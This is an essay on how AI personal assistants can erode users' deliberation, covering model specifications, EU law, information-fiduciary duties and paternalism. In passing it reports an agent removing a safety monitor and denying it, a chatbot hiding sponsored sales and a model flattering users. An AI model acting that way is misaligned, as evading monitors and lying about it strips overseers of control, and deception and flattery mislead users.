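The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) described the assistant as "fundamentally a tool" and aimed to maximise users' autonomy, which it linked to their ability to use and customise the tool. It also discouraged behaviour that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. A person can be completely free to customise a tool and still let it do all their thinking, so autonomy in that sense offers little protection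 for deliberation.

The current version of the Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026, goes further. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganisation around five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI takes this to mean strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

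Some of the new rules address situations like Ruth's. KIberblick reports that a model should distinguish what a user said from what it has inferred, and should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. When something is unclear or sensitive, or a mistake would be serious, the model should state its assumption or ask. Users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation. An assistant that followed these rules might have told Ruth it had guessed from her calendar that she was tired, and asked if that was right.

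The blog post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage on what a model should do when it suspects that a user will regret something, such as sending an angry email. The model can raise the point and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". Giving Ruth a finished refusal with a Send button comes close to doing that, although she still had to press it.

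The Spec leaves a good deal open. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that most of its rules are defaults that users and developers can change. Mowshowitz's main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases. Whether to draft a refusal to a friend is harder to decide than how to handle changed bank details, because the draft is useful and the harm, if any, is slight.

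Anthropic publishes a comparable document for Claude, called a constitution. The January 2026 version accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. Under the constitution, Claude should not encourage reliance beyond that, and should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. The endorsement test fits everyday judgment well, since it allows the television refund and puts the invitation in doubt. But it also requires the model to guess what its user would think on reflection, which is the same kind of guess as the one about Ruth's tiredness.

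Neither company promises that its models comply. OpenAI writes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) says that the constitution directly shapes Claude's training, but that Claude's behaviour might not always match it. Constantin adds that in the week before the new Spec appeared, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. That concerns honesty more than agency, but requiring a model to explain how it used someone's memories does little good if the explanation is false.

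Outside tests have used their own standards, not the companies' documents. In HumanAgencyBench, even the best-scoring company's models were far from consistent in leaving major life decisions to the user. The clearest sign that training can help is that Claude flattered users about relationships less after Anthropic trained it not to. Both results come from conversations that users started. Only the maker of a proactive assistant could currently measure how often it follows such rules when it writes a notification.

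### What friction does to a business

A company that adds friction to its assistant can lose business immediately, because people who find it slow may use it less or switch to a rival. Any benefit to their judgment would take months to appear and might never show up in the company's figures. In simulation, the recommender that respected users' original preferences got less engagement. If Muse paused before each purchase, Meta would collect fewer commissions.

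Companies have good commercial reasons to check payments, because when an assistant books the wrong hotel, its maker pays refunds and loses goodwill. They have much weaker reasons to check whether Ruth wanted to see her friend, since she won't ask for compensation if the assistant gets that wrong.

A company can also add friction where it benefits the company rather than the user. Websites have long made it easy to subscribe and hard to cancel. An assistant that earns commission could ask "Are you sure?" before a return but not before a purchase, and the question would look like a courtesy. A rule that only required more friction wouldn't prevent this.

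### What European law covers

European law already covers parts of the problem, though lawmakers were thinking more of advertisers, social networks and employers than of personal assistants. If Ruth lived in the European Union, three laws would be relevant.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans companies from processing data about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and certain other sensitive subjects, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. The ban also covers some data from which sensitive information can be inferred. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that put some officials' declarations of interests online, including their partners' names. The court held that publishing a partner's name counted as processing sensitive data because the name can reveal someone's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta, the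 court added that the ban applies whether or not the information revealed is correct.

An assistant that concluded from Ruth's calendar that she had a sleep disorder would therefore need a legal basis for handling health data, even if she slept well. "Tired this week" is a doubtful case. "Prefers quiet evenings" and "introverted" are almost certainly outside the ban, although either could shape more of her life than a medical label would. The GDPR also gives her rights over ordinary personal data, including the right to see it and the right to have mistakes corrected, though she has to suspect a mistake before she can ask for a correction.

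Consent is the larger gap, because Ruth could agree to the use of her health data while hurrying through the assistant's setup. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Declining a supper invitation hardly has such an effect, and the decision wasn't fully automated because Ruth pressed the button.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned certain AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. For the ban to apply, the technique must materially distort a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

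These conditions are hard to meet. The chatbot that hid its intention to sell sponsored books used deception and clearly changed what people bought, but buying a slightly worse novel is not a significant harm. Using the same technique to sell pensions might cause one. Ruth's assistant did not deceive anyone on purpose, and one missed evening would not count as a significant harm. The preamble to the Act mentions harms that build up over time, so someone whose assistant gradually cut them off from their friends might have a case. They would still have to show that a prohibited technique caused the harm, rather than a series of well-meant guesses.

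The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one profiling-free version of each recommender system, such as a social network's feed. The Act also bans platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate people, which could cover some misplaced friction.

The lawmakers wrote those duties for services that spread content to the public or search the web, so they may not cover a private assistant that drafts an email. If the duty to offer an unprofiled version did apply, that version would lose most of its usefulness for booking travel, but it might have served Ruth better on Thursday. It would have read Tom's message without any record of her late nights, and so would have had no grounds for suggesting that she stay at home.

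None of the three laws protects deliberation itself. An assistant could hold only accurate, lawfully obtained data and deceive no one, yet still leave its user with very little practice making decisions.

### A duty of loyalty

Some legal scholars would give companies new legal duties to their users. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Jack Balkin of Yale Law School compared online companies with doctors and lawyers. Clients have to reveal a great deal to these professionals and can't easily check their work, so the law requires doctors and lawyers to be loyal and not to use what they learn against their clients. Balkin argued that companies holding large amounts of personal data should have similar, though narrower, duties. The Data Care Act of 2018, a bill in the United States Senate, would have created such duties, but it did not pass.

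The comparison suits a personal assistant even better than the social networks Balkin had in mind, because an assistant acts in its user's name and a social network rarely does. A duty of loyalty would apply most clearly to money. If Muse recommended the $300 room because Meta earned a larger commission on it than on an equally good one at $200, Meta would have put its own interest before its customer's. A company could breach the duty without deceiving or seriously harming anyone, so the duty would cover many cases that the AI Act's ban does not.

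Lina Khan and David Pozen, in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), object that the directors of such companies already owe loyalty to shareholders, and that a business built on advertising can't easily serve both shareholders and users. Advertising companies earn more when people stay longer, whereas doctors don't usually earn more by keeping patients in the waiting room. A company might also meet a vague duty by rewriting its terms of service without changing its business. Their criticism is weaker for assistants that people pay for by subscription.

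The model itself may also have a conflict of interest. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* presents an article that raises the question of how loyalty to Anthropic would affect Claude's answers to people who want to compare it with competitors. An assistant has a smaller version of this conflict when it advises its user on whether to keep paying for it.

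A duty of loyalty would do little about honest mistakes or lost practice in making decisions. A devoted private secretary can decline every dinner invitation for twenty years and sincerely believe this serves the employer. The duty also doesn't settle which of a person's interests should come first. If an assistant prioritized Ruth's wish for an easy Thursday, it would write the refusal, but if it prioritized her friendship with Tom, it would show her his message.

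### Is protecting deliberation paternalistic?

Ruth is an adult, and she may think that how carefully she answers her friends is her own business. A company that makes her stop and reflect has decided for her that she should. People have always made most small choices by habit, and designers who treat habit as a fault are imposing their own taste for deliberation, which the researchers who study it share. The 2021 experiment gives this objection some support, because friction helped most among people who already enjoyed thinking hard. A single parent with two jobs might benefit less from each pause, and would lose time they can't spare.

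This objection is strong against compulsory friction on ordinary decisions, but much weaker against changing the assistant's defaults. Ruth's assistant had to show her something first, and its designers chose the draft. Showing Tom's message first would take no option away and would impose on her no more than the existing order does. If anything, it is more paternalistic for an assistant to guess that she needs rest and write to her friend on that basis.

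John Stuart Mill firmly opposed paternalism, but in *On Liberty* (1859) he allowed one relevant exception. If someone is about to cross a bridge without knowing it is unsafe, and there is no time to warn them, a passer-by may pull them back, because they don't want to fall into the river. If they know about the danger and still want to cross, the choice is usually theirs. On this view, an assistant may make sure that a user who is turning something down knows what she is refusing, but it may not hold back her message until she gives a good enough reason.

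OpenAI's rules set much the same limit. Mowshowitz summarises the company's position as warning people who are being foolish and then letting them go ahead. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) cites human autonomy as a reason for having models follow a chain of instructions instead of pursuing their own idea of the good of humanity. The Spec also identifies the opposite danger, that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants has replaced their judgment with its own.

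A harder case arises when what a person wants now conflicts with what they asked for earlier. Suppose that in September Ruth asks the assistant always to show her each friend's message before drafting a reply. In November, at midnight, she finds this maddening and wants the draft. If the assistant refuses, it enforces her earlier wish over her present one. If it gives way at once, the rule protects her only when she doesn't need it. A reasonable compromise would let her override the rule with a single tap, for that message only.

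Some people will switch off every protection, and an assistant designed to respect their autonomy has to let them. If they do so knowingly, they are delegating in the strict sense. Ruth never made that choice, though her assistant's makers could have asked her once whether she wanted it to answer her friends.
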